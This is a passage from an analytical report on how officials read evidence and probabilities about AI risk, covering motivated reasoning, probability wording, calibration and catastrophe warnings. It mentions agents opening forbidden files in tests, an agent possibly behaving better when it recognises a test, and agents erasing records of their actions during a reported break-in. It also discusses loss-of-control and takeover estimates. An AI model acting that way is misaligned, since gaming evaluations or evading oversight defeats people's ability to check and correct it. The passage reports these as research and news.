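The minimum wage story is longer and harder to follow, and staff with middling political views also did badly on it, so the 20-point drop may be weaker evidence of bias than the researchers think. Better evidence is that errors varied with staff's opinions about income inequality. When the figures showed that a higher minimum wage had reduced the incomes of the poorest, the staff most in favour of equality were 6.3 points less likely to read them correctly than staff with middling views. When the figures showed the opposite, the staff most in favour of inequality were 7.2 points less likely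 to do so. These opinions made no detectable difference to how staff read the skin cream figures.

The estimated gap between civil servants at opposite ends of the opinion scale is about 13 or 14 points, far smaller than the gaps among Danish politicians. Civil servants may be less biased because they don't have to defend their opinions to voters. But the questions also differed. Opinions on private schools bear directly on a comparison of private and public schools, whereas opinions on inequality are only a rough guide to what someone hopes to learn about the minimum wage.

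The researchers also tested whether discussion helped. At a retreat, 81 economists from the British department did a version of the task alone in the morning, and most of them did it again in pairs in the afternoon. Accuracy rose by 12%, though they may have improved partly because they had already seen the problem.

Discussion did not reduce the effect of wording in a version of the Asian Disease problem. In the main survey, 22% of staff chose the gamble when the outcomes were worded as gains and 65% when they were worded as losses, and the wording mattered just as much to the pairs at the retreat. The researchers suspect that discussion helps when one partner can show the other the right answer, as with a table of figures. A choice between a certain result and a gamble has no right answer.

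### Evidence that has no single correct reading

Calculating the percentages in each Danish table gives one correct answer, so wrong answers that follow people's opinions reveal a bias. Evidence about AI usually requires judgment as well as arithmetic. Careful officials who read the same safety test results can disagree about whether the test resembles real use, whether the testers tried hard enough to find dangerous behaviour, and whether the system would act differently outside the laboratory.

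An official can reject an unwelcome AI test by questioning its design, and no calculation can prove her wrong. This makes motivated reasoning easier to practise and harder to detect, since an official who questions the design for good reasons will look the same. The Danish gaps of up to about 50 points therefore can't be used to estimate how much bias affects officials' reading of AI evidence.

Officials can even reasonably disagree about whether a test is sound after seeing the same result. In a hypothetical example, two officials each think there is a 50% chance that a test is sound. A sound test is right nine times out of ten, and an unsound one is right half the time. The test indicates that an AI system is dangerous.

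| | Official who thought danger unlikely | Official who thought danger likely |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the system is dangerous, before the test | 10% | 90% |
| Chance that the system is dangerous, after the test | 21% | 95% |
| Chance that the test is sound, before the result | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the test is sound, after the result | 26% | 62% |

Both officials have followed Bayes' rule exactly. The first now trusts the test much less because it contradicted something she had been fairly sure of, but she has also doubled her estimate of the danger. Losing trust in the test while leaving her estimate at 10% would have been a sign of motivated reasoning. If the test had indicated that the system was safe, the second official would have lost trust in it instead, and she should have lowered her estimate from 90% to 79%.

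A researcher could use this to study real officials. She would ask them for both numbers, show a random half an alarming test result and the rest a reassuring one, and then ask for both numbers again.

### Two senators read one evaluation

Suppose a government institute gives two AI agents ordinary office tasks and counts how often each opens files it has no permission to see.

| | Test runs | Runs with a violation | Rate |
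|---|---|---|---|
| Older agent | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Newer agent | 600 | 18 | 3% |

Senator Ames favours fast development, and Senator Boyd favours regulation. Boyd announces that violations have nearly doubled, which is an error because the institute ran the newer agent three times as often. Ames is also wrong to announce that the test proves the newer agent is safer, because a difference at least this large would appear by chance in about one comparison in five if both agents had the same underlying violation rate. The figures are mild evidence that the newer agent breaks the rules less often.

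The senators then argue about what the test means. Ames says the institute left the forbidden files in plain sight, so the agents would cause less trouble in a real office. Boyd says the newer agent may have recognised the test and behaved better than it normally would. Either could be right, and neither is wrong to raise the point.

Their treatment of other tests is more revealing. If Ames praised the same method last month, when an agent passed, he needs a reason for rejecting it now. Boyd can partly defend trusting bad results more than good ones, because an agent might hide bad behaviour but would have little reason to fake it. That justifies giving a clean result less weight, but not ignoring it. If a clean result could never lower her estimate of the danger, then by the rules of probability a violation could not raise it either. By the same rules, Ames cannot take reassurance from clean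 results if he dismisses every violation as a quirk of the test.

Senator Boyd might also switch measures after seeing the results. If companies ran the older agent 200,000 times a month and will run the newer one a million times, expected monthly violations would rise from 10,000 to 30,000 even though the rate has fallen. Boyd can reasonably care more about the total than the rate. But if she uses whichever looks worse in each case, she is choosing the measure to suit her conclusion.

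Danish researchers found similar behavior among politicians. Left-leaning politicians generally ranked pupils' well-being above academic results, but reversed the order when they saw evidence that public schools did better academically.

Finally, Ames may accept a 3% violation rate because the software is useful, while Boyd finds it intolerable. They disagree about values, so no test could show that either has misread the evidence.

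Officials can misread real incident counts in the same ways. The AI Incident Database recorded more than 260 cases worldwide this year in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), published in October. An official who cites a rising count as proof that AI is becoming more dangerous ignores the growth in AI use. The count also leaves out unreported incidents, so calling 260 a tiny number is a mistake too.

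### How far AI policy has divided by party

Motivated reasoning requires a conclusion to defend. The Danish councillors had long-held opinions about private providers, but AI is a newer issue, and American legislators at first agreed about much of it. In Jacobson and colleagues' 2021 survey of state legislators, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Among Democrats, 76% agreed that AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern, as did 70% of Republicans.

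The parties differed more about what to do. Two-thirds of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, most of whom preferred looser oversight. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support giving the government more capacity and expertise in AI. Only 129 offices answered, so these figures are rough.

Jacobson and colleagues found a similar pattern in four laws. Legislators divided most when AI became part of an older argument, particularly about race. In 2019, an Idaho bill on software that predicts whether defendants awaiting trial pose a risk passed with support from both parties, after its sponsors dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias and kept a requirement for transparency. The same year, Illinois legislators from both parties supported a law that made employers tell job applicants when AI would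 assess their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that required companies to report applicants' race. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote, but some of its opponents supported a 2022 bill on facial recognition.

Other research also finds that the parties are only partly divided on AI. Grossmann (2025), in *Making AI policy*, interviewed the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi, who had studied 181 state bills on AI from 2018 to 2022. Democrats were more interested in bills to protect consumers, but neither party was clearly more interested in the rest, which mostly concerned economic development. Grossmann also summarises a study by Heonuk Ha, who found that Democrats in Congress were more active on AI legislation and more positive about promoting the technology. These findings are a reason not to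 assume that Democrats always want to hear bad news about AI and Republicans good news.

Division has since grown in some places. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of AI and work in 33 parliaments, describes AI as an emerging area of party conflict. It distinguishes parties' views of AI as a threat or an opportunity for workers from the policies they want in response. This distinction is useful because officials who agree about the evidence can disagree about the remedy without any motivated reasoning.

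Polls of American voters in autumn 2026 found little partisan disagreement about the basic danger of AI. The Los Angeles Times reported a poll in which about eight in ten adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Among likely voters in Georgia, 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted the government to do more to regulate AI, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The division is clearer over China. Goddard reports that Trump's voters were particularly likely to want to keep the American lead.

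Neither party has a consistent advantage with voters on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports a September poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more to handle AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats.

However, officials may read evidence on AI in a motivated way even if their party has no line on it. The Danish effect also appeared for road maintenance, which is much less controversial than schools, because the councillors had general opinions about public and private provision. Many American legislators have equally firm opinions about government regulation, and evidence on whether companies can police themselves bears directly on those opinions. An official may also have a personal commitment, such as a promise to bring data centres to her district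 or a long record of warning about AI.

Who provides the evidence may affect how officials receive it. The largest party difference in the 2021 survey was over private companies, which Republicans thought much more important to listen to than Democrats did. Both parties ranked academic researchers second among seven groups on the ethical and social effects of AI. A researcher could check whether legislators still trust academics when a result is unwelcome by showing them the same safety test and randomly attributing it to a university or a company.

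## How officials state and read probabilities

The Danish councillors and the development staff read tables that had one correct answer. An official deciding about an uncertain danger usually gets a probability instead, often from an analyst who has put it into words. The analyst can get the probability wrong, and the official can misread it.

### Probability words in intelligence reports

In March 1951 American intelligence analysts reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the report, what odds they meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the planner, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent wrote in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he then asked the colleagues who had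 approved the phrase with him, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent drew up a chart that assigned numbers to five expressions. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, plus or minus about 12 points. He wanted to reserve "possible", "could" and "may" for important matters on which analysts had no basis for estimating odds. By that rule, the AI Security Institute's statement in November 2026 that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to control them means only that this is neither certain nor impossible. An MP could take it to mean 2% or 50% without misreading it.

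Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought fixed definitions gave language a bogus precision. Kent never got an agreed vocabulary. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes a case that shows how vague wording can mislead. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. Kennedy took this to mean good odds and approved the Bay of Pigs invasion.

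The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015) now requires their analysts to choose from a fixed list of terms when they state a likelihood. British Defence Intelligence had its own list in 2015. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), by Ho, Budescu and colleagues, compared both lists with how about 25 British analysts understood the terms. The last column of the table shows the average of the percentages that these analysts thought best fitted each term.

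| Term | US range | British range in 2015 | British analysts' own reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | 1–5% | Under 10% | 17% |
| Very (or highly) unlikely | 5–20% | Under 10% | 18% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 15–20% | 28% |
| Even chance | 45–55% | Not on the list | 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 55–70% | 74% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 75–85% | 83% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Over 90% | 89% |

The two allies gave different probability ranges to every term they shared, and British analysts often interpreted terms as probabilities outside the official British ranges. Their average for "remote" was far above both allies' official ranges, but their answers varied so widely that a few very high ones probably raised the average.

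The American list also has no term for a risk below 1%, and "remote" covers both 1% and 5%. This imprecision hardly matters for an event that would do modest damage. But a catastrophe's expected harm is five times as large at 5% as at 1%, so an official who reads only "remote" lacks much of the information they need.

ODNI asks analysts to keep likelihood separate from confidence, which describes how good the basis for a judgment is. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and anyone can say so with high confidence. An institute might put the chance of some AI accident at 10% with low confidence, meaning that next month's tests could easily change the figure. Analysts are not allowed to state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, but they still confuse readers by giving only one. In a 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election, the CIA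 and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". The key judgments used none of the listed terms for likelihood.

### Better lists and the case for numbers

Officials drew up these lists without testing how readers understood the terms. Ho and colleagues based theirs on ratings from 34 Canadian intelligence analysts, who judged how well each percentage from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten, could replace each of eight phrases. The researchers averaged the ratings for each phrase and set the boundary between two neighbouring phrases where the second began to fit better than the first.

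They then checked the new ranges against the readings of the British analysts, who had not helped set them. These readings fell within the new ranges 79% of the time, compared with 53% for the American list and 56% for the British one. The improvement was largest at the extremes, where the new ranges were wider than the American ones. Wider ranges are easier to match, however, and an official would learn even less about a very small risk from a "remote" that extended further up the scale.

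Readers often misinterpret probability phrases even when they have the definitions. When members of the public in Britain and Australia read sentences from reports by the UN's climate panel, with the panel's table for converting phrases to probabilities available, their best estimates matched the table only about a quarter of the time. Ho and colleagues recommend putting the number next to the phrase, as in "very likely (90–95%)".

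Numbers also preserve distinctions that words lose. Friedman, Baker and colleagues took 888,328 percentage forecasts of international events by 1,832 volunteers and rounded each to the middle of the range that a verbal expression covers. When they allowed only two categories, roughly what a reader learns from "we judge that" or "we doubt that", accuracy fell by 31% on average. With three categories, to match low, moderate and high confidence, it fell by 12%. With the seven ranges on ODNI's list, it fell by only 0.7% overall, but by 6% for each year's most accurate 2% of forecasters.

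So most forecasters would lose little by using ODNI's list if everyone read it correctly, which the British analysts did not. The volunteers were mostly outside government and their questions closed after 76 days on average, so the results don't show whether anyone can make fine distinctions about AI risks several years away.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Officials are well calibrated if about 30% of the statements they call 30% likely turn out to be true, and likewise for other probabilities. They are overconfident if their probabilities are too close to 0% or 100%.

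The Brier score measures accuracy in a single number. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false, averaged over all the statements:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A lower score is better. Suppose an official gives a 90% probability to each of 100 statements, and 57 turn out to be true.

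score for each true statement: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01

score for each false statement: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

average: (57 × 0.01 + 43 × 0.81) / 100 ≈ 0.354

She would have scored 0.245 if she had said 57% each time, and 0.25 if she had said 50%, which amounts to admitting she had no idea. Choosing whole percentages at random would have given her about 0.335 on average, so her confidence made her do worse than chance. If 90 of the 100 statements had been true, as she implied, she would have scored 0.09.

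An official can be well calibrated without being useful. If half the statements in a test are true, someone who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, although she hasn't separated any true statements from false ones. She gets a Brier score of 0.25, a measure that rewards both calibration and the ability to tell true statements from false ones.

The Brier score is a poor guide to judgments about rare disasters. An official who gives a 60% probability to an event with a real chance of 50% worsens their expected score by 0.01. An official who gives 3% to an event with a real chance of 0.1% worsens it by less than 0.001, despite overstating the danger thirtyfold. An analyst could therefore score very well on hundreds of ordinary questions and still be badly wrong about the few that matter most.

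### Officials who read words or numbers

In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. Opponents of numerical probabilities argue that numbers make a guess look like a measurement, so decision makers act on it too readily. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this argument in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) with 407 officials taking advanced military courses, 208 at the National War College and 199 at Air University. Of these, 62% were American officers around the rank of colonel, 13% foreign officers, and 25% civilians from the intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies.

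The 208 officials at the War College read three vignettes. In one, ISIS was holding three American aid workers, and special forces had rehearsed a rescue. The others proposed a drone strike and help for local forces fighting an insurgency. The researchers randomly assigned each official to read the probabilities as either words or numbers. They also varied the odds. In the hostage vignette, the chance that the hostages were at the suspected compound was 50%, 65% or 80%. Officials rated their support for acting and for waiting for more information on seven-point scales. The 199 officials at Air University read only the hostage vignette, with the middle odds.

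At Air University, average support for the rescue was 5.33 among officials who read the probabilities in words and 4.52 among those who read them as numbers. Support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. The numbers therefore made these officials more cautious, the opposite of what opponents of using numbers had predicted.

At the War College, the effect of numbers on support for acting across all the vignettes was small (−0.10) and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). Numbers lowered support for the rescue by 0.92 points in the middle version, which is very similar to the result among Air University officials, who read the same version. They had no clear effect on support for the drone strike or the aid. Among 1,458 online participants, numbers reduced support for all three proposals, by 0.45 points on average. For officials, the evidence of an effect is good for the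 middle version of the rescue vignette and weak elsewhere.

Friedman and colleagues do not know whether the officials who read numbers thought harder about the risks or distrusted figures. They found no sign that numbers confused people. A third possible explanation is that the two groups in effect judged missions with different probabilities, because officials may not understand "likely" as the 65% that the researchers substituted for it. The British analysts' readings give a rough idea of how large that gap might be.

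| Event in the rescue vignette | Word | Number | British analysts' reading of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hostages are at the compound | Likely | 65% | 74% |
| Special forces get them out alive, if they are there | Very likely | 80% | 83% |
| ISIS wounds or kills American soldiers | Even chance | 50% | 50% |
| The raid accidentally wounds or kills civilians | Unlikely | 35% | 28% |

Multiplying the first figure by the second gives the chance of bringing the hostages home, which is 52% for an official who read the numbers and about 62% for one who read the words as the British analysts did. The second official also sees less danger to civilians. If American officers understood the words the same way, they had good reason to support the rescue more, and their answers show no bias. They would still have misunderstood what the vignette meant, much as Kennedy misunderstood the Joint Chiefs.

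### Officials who produce their own probabilities

In the second experiment, the 208 War College officials and 1,561 online participants estimated probabilities themselves. They answered 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014 and whether President Bashar al-Assad of Syria would be dead or out of the country within six months. Some had to answer in percentages and others with one of seven phrases, from "remote" to "almost certain".

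Officials who used numbers had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words. Their estimates were an average of 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 for those who used words. This extra confidence accounts for the difference in accuracy, since the numerical estimates were least accurate when they were most confident.

To score phrases, the researchers converted each one to the average of the percentages that went with it on each question. With other methods the gap shrank to as little as 6%, although it remained statistically significant. The list of phrases may also hide officials' overconfidence from the scorer and from any minister who reads the report. An official who is privately sure that a statement is false can say 0% if she has to give a number. If she has to pick a phrase, she says "remote", and the researcher converts it to a more moderate figure than she had in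 mind.

Most of the gap came from the least accurate officials. Without the worst quarter, it fell to 5%, and among officials who did better than the median there was no significant difference. Friedman and colleagues therefore suspect that training or more effort would largely remove the problem. Still, an agency that told its analysts to start using percentages might get more extreme estimates from the least accurate ones, at least at first.

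### Sixty-three thousand judgments

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) reports a much larger set of judgments that he collected from 2015 to 2023 at military colleges in the United States, Canada and Norway and at the NATO Defense College. The set contains 63,130 estimates by 1,894 officials, 73% military and 27% civilian, from more than forty NATO allies and partners. It includes estimates from the War College class of 2015, so it is not wholly independent of the 2017 experiments. In most classes more than 90% of officials took part, a far higher rate than researchers usually get from politicians.

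The officials judged the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

| What officials said about a statement | Share of such statements that were true |
|---|---|
| 90% likely | 57% |
| 10% likely | 32% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% |
| "Remote" | 12% |

The first row is the case scored above. Even when officials said 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of officials scored worse than if they had always answered 50%. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they did know something. But they overstated their certainty so much that they lost the benefit of that knowledge, and 96% would have scored better if they had been less certain about everything.

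The 12% rate for "remote" is within the range on the list used in the experiment, an older American one that divided the scale into seven equal parts, so "remote" meant anything up to 14%. The present American definition is 1–5%, and 12% is more than twice its upper limit. The 68% rate for "almost certain" is too low under either definition, since the term meant at least 86% even on the old list.

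A quiz can make any group look overconfident if its questions are chosen for their surprising answers. But Friedman found similar results for nearly every subset of his more than 250 questions, and officials were even more overconfident about future events, where no one could have chosen questions that way. The officials answered quickly and with nothing at stake, so analysts who have weeks to write a report may do better. One study found Canadian intelligence forecasts too cautious. Friedman presents his results as a measure of officials' first intuitions, which he thinks influence their later judgments.

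He also found that officials were too ready to believe whatever statement he put to them. In some surveys, half the officials judged the chance that the Islamist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half judged the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two groups' average answers should add up to 100%, or very slightly less to allow for a tie. Across 280 such questions, they added up to 110% on average, and to more than 100% on 244 of the questions.

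Someone who asks officials about AI could therefore influence their answers by choosing which statement to put to them. For example, officials might give a new safety rule a higher chance of working if asked how likely it is to work than if asked how likely it is to fail. A minister can guard against this by asking for the probability of every possible outcome and checking that the figures add up to 100%. Friedman recommends something similar for intelligence analysts. In 2002, analysts concentrated on whether Iraq's aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium and gave too little weight to the correct explanation, that they were for rockets.

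### Two minutes of training

Calibration training usually has several rounds, in which people estimate probabilities, learn how well they did, and try again. Friedman could survey officials only once, so he gave 689 of them a page to read first and compared them with 643 who did not see it. The page said that earlier groups had been overconfident, showed their calibration curve, and said that almost all of them would have done better by being less certain. Officials spent about two minutes on it.

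Officials who read the training material had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). The officials were randomly assigned, and a difference this large would very rarely arise by chance. But the trained officials still did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. Nearly all their improvement came from being less certain rather than from judging better. Friedman tested them only once, so he cannot say whether the effect lasted even a week.

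Longer courses have also helped. Friedman reports that Kelly and Mandel made intelligence analysts more accurate with six instructional videos, and that the Good Judgment Project, which collected the 888,328 forecasts mentioned earlier, improved its volunteers' forecasts with an hour of online training.

Friedman advises officials to treat a 90% judgment as closer to 60% and a 10% judgment as closer to 40%, whether the judgment is their own or someone else's. This suits questions like his, where many of the statements were true, but it would be bad advice for rare events. An engineer's estimate that a dam has a 1% chance of failing this year may be based on the record of thousands of dams, and a minister who raised it to 35% would order evacuations across the country. There is no such record for catastrophes caused by AI, so nobody knows how much a minister should adjust an expert's figure,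 or in which direction.

### What waiting for information means in AI policy

In the hostage vignette, officials who read probabilities as numbers were less willing to act and more willing to wait. If the same happened with AI, the effect on policy would depend on whether companies could sell their systems in the meantime. Waiting would delay regulation if companies could keep selling their systems while the government considered a rule, but it would delay deployment if they needed a licence first.

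Whether waiting is a mistake depends partly on whether more evidence can settle the question. Suppose a new system has an even chance of being dangerous and a test will show whether it is. A dangerous system does £200 million of harm in a year on sale, while keeping a safe one off the market for a year costs the public £80 million in lost benefits. Without a test, the expected cost is £40 million for a year's ban and £100 million for permission, so a government that had to decide at once should choose the ban. If it waits for the test, the only cost is for the time the test takes, because afterwards it can make the right choice.

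| | Expected cost of a three-month wait | Expected cost of a six-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| The system stays on sale meanwhile | £25 million | £50 million |
| The system stays off sale meanwhile | £10 million | £20 million |

Waiting three months is better than an immediate ban in both countries, but waiting six months is better only in the country that keeps the system off sale. In the other country, the expected harm from the system over six more months would exceed the loss from a ban. Numbers that made officials more patient would therefore improve decisions in one country and could worsen them in the other.

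A researcher could describe the same AI safety test to a group of officials, randomly vary whether the description stated probabilities in words or numbers, and separately vary whether the system stayed on sale during further tests. If numbers increased support for waiting equally in both cases, officials would be responding to the numbers without considering the consequences of waiting. Nobody has run this experiment on officials, and numbers may not increase support for waiting in every decision, since in the War College results they barely changed views on the drone strike or the aid.

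Companies and campaigners could exploit such a habit. Where systems can be sold without a licence, a company that opposes a new rule would gain by insisting that the government put a percentage on every danger before it acts. Where a licence is required, campaigners who want to hold back a system could make the same demand. Both could reasonably argue that percentages are clearer than words, and an official would need to ask what each side expected to happen during the delay.

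## Warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe

The officials at the military colleges judged statements that a researcher could check. Officials have no record against which to check a warning that AI could cause a catastrophe, because such a catastrophe has never happened. In 2025 and 2026 they received many of these warnings from scientists, forecasters and people connected with AI companies. Some warnings included a probability, while others used words such as "implausible", described how a catastrophe might happen, or set a deadline for preventing one.

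### Two editions of an international report

At a 2023 summit in Britain, governments asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Its two editions, published in January 2025 and February 2026, both discuss loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can't regain it, or could do so only at enormous cost.

Both editions describe the likelihood of loss of control in words. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that some experts considered it implausible, some thought it likely, and some saw a modest likelihood that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) mention only experts who consider it implausible and experts who think it likely enough to merit attention. A minister who compared the editions might conclude that the most worried experts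 had changed their minds, but the writers may simply have condensed the earlier description.

Bengio and colleagues also explain that a loss of control would require AI systems that could undermine human control and tended to do so, and people would have to deploy them where they had the opportunity. They judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities, but they used evidence published before December 2025. During the Hugging Face break-in the following July, OpenAI's agents tried to erase the record of what they had done, according to NDTV Profit's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). That was far from a permanent loss of control, but evading oversight is one of the abilities Bengio and colleagues list.

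### Hinton in Washington and Dublin

In September 2026 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, briefed members of Congress in private. Stan (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that Senator Bernie Sanders organised the event for both parties and also invited Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and the physicist Max Tegmark. Hinton called the break-in a "little Chernobyl" and, when asked how long lawmakers had to act, said "maybe a year, but not much more than a year".

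News reports of the briefing mention no probability. A legislator can learn from Hinton's deadline when to act, but not how likely a disaster is if she does nothing.

In November he passed on a warning from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano had told an audience in Toronto that if laboratories built as fast as they could and nobody intervened, the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly a coin flip, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years.

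Christiano's estimates of 15% and, two months later, 50% can be consistent, because the 50% applies only if nobody intervenes. An official might mistake the difference for a jump in his estimate. If both figures cover the same event and the same three years, Christiano must put the chance that nobody intervenes at no more than 30%, because 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15. He must put it lower still, because he sees some danger even with intervention.

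Hinton said he would tell government leaders about Christiano's warning that Friday, 13 November. On that day he attended a meeting of European Union leaders in Dublin.

### How far the experts' numbers differ

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results. The institute described a slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

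*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. Participants in a Delphi study can usually revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives the main results. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an older and much smaller project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The concerned participants were all specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters.

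| Source | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years | By 2030 | 0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if rapid |
| Same | Same | By 2050 | 1% if slow, 5% if rapid |
| Same | Same | By 2100 | 2% if slow, 10% if rapid |
| Same | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | 62% |
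| MIT, Delphi panel | Catastrophic outcome | Five years | At least 10% for each of 18 kinds of risk |
| *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* | AI causes an existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 20% among the concerned, 0.12% among the sceptics |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | Three years | 15% |
| Hinton, December 2024 | AI causes human extinction | Thirty years | 10–20% |

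Much of the variation arises because the experts were estimating different things. *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken* says that for the Delphi panel, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. For the Forecasting Research Institute, it meant the deaths of about 800 million people at today's population. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would roughly meet the Delphi panel's threshold for a catastrophe, but would count only as a "major harm event" in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey.

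An official also can't add up the Delphi figures. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they all described the same event, it could be as low as 10%. The actual chance is somewhere between, since one AI-assisted cyberattack could fall under several headings.

The 20% and 0.12% are harder to reconcile, because both groups were estimating the same event. But experts who disagree moderately about each step of an argument can disagree far more about its conclusion. Bengio and colleagues list three things that would have to go wrong. An expert who gives each a 58% chance, assuming the previous ones have happened, gets about 20% overall. An expert who gives each a 10.6% chance gets about 0.12%. The participants may not have reasoned this way, but such a gap can arise without either side being unreasonable.

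The estimates also depend on what forecasters expect governments to do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity. If officials treat a low estimate as a reason not to make such rules, they remove one of the reasons the estimate was low.

### How officials replied

In Dublin, EU leaders made AI a separate strategic topic for the first time and discussed cooperation on the safety of advanced systems, along with jobs, democracy and Europe's dependence on foreign models. António Costa, president of the European Council, said they would return to the topic twelve weeks later, on 5 February 2027, according to NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026). If Christiano's 15% were right and the danger were spread evenly over three years, about 1.2 percentage points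 of it would fall in those twelve weeks. The delay matters only as far as the leaders could have reduced the danger sooner, and they may use the time to prepare better proposals.

After the Washington briefing, Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, compared the break-in to science fiction and said that people must control AI, not the other way round. Sanders said he thought members felt a growing urgency, according to Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*. But Sanders had organised the briefing, so his reaction is weak evidence of how undecided legislators took it. Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran have proposed legislation requiring developers to keep the technical ability to slow, pause or shut down dangerous systems, and Sanders has proposed legislation to ban superintelligence and temporarily stop advanced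 development, according to Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time*. NDTV Profit reported that substantive AI regulation remained stalled in the Senate.

Two responses from 2025 explicitly address loss of control. A California law, Senate Bill 53, includes it among the critical safety incidents that developers should identify and report, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). A bill by the senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control is. The bill is the only one of these responses that would make officials produce their own estimate.

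The ministers who wrote forewords to the 2026 report were more reserved. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, wrote about trust, adoption and prosperity without naming any particular danger. His Indian counterpart, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called safety a critical priority and noted that few quantitative benchmarks exist for managing the risks. Forewords are ceremonial, so they are poor evidence of what either minister thinks.

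Governments have also restricted AI models directly. On 12 June 2026 the United States used an export-control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The use of export controls suggests the government was at least as concerned about who was using the models as about an accident. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

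None of these responses shows that the officials misjudged a probability. Showing that would require knowing how likely and how bad they thought the harm would be, and how much they thought it would cost to prevent.

### Three errors with small probabilities

An official who hears that a disaster has a 1% chance can treat the chance as higher than 1%, treat it as zero, or react the same way whatever the number is.

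**Overweighting.** Prospect theory includes a formula for the weight that people give to a probability *p*. Tversky and Kahneman published it in 1992:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weight people give an outcome equals its probability. The choices of a small group of graduate students gave an estimated γ of 0.69 for losses. At that value, a 10% chance gets a weight of 17%, a 1% chance gets 4%, and a 0.1% chance gets 0.8%. The last figure is a guess, because the smallest chance in the experiment was 1%.

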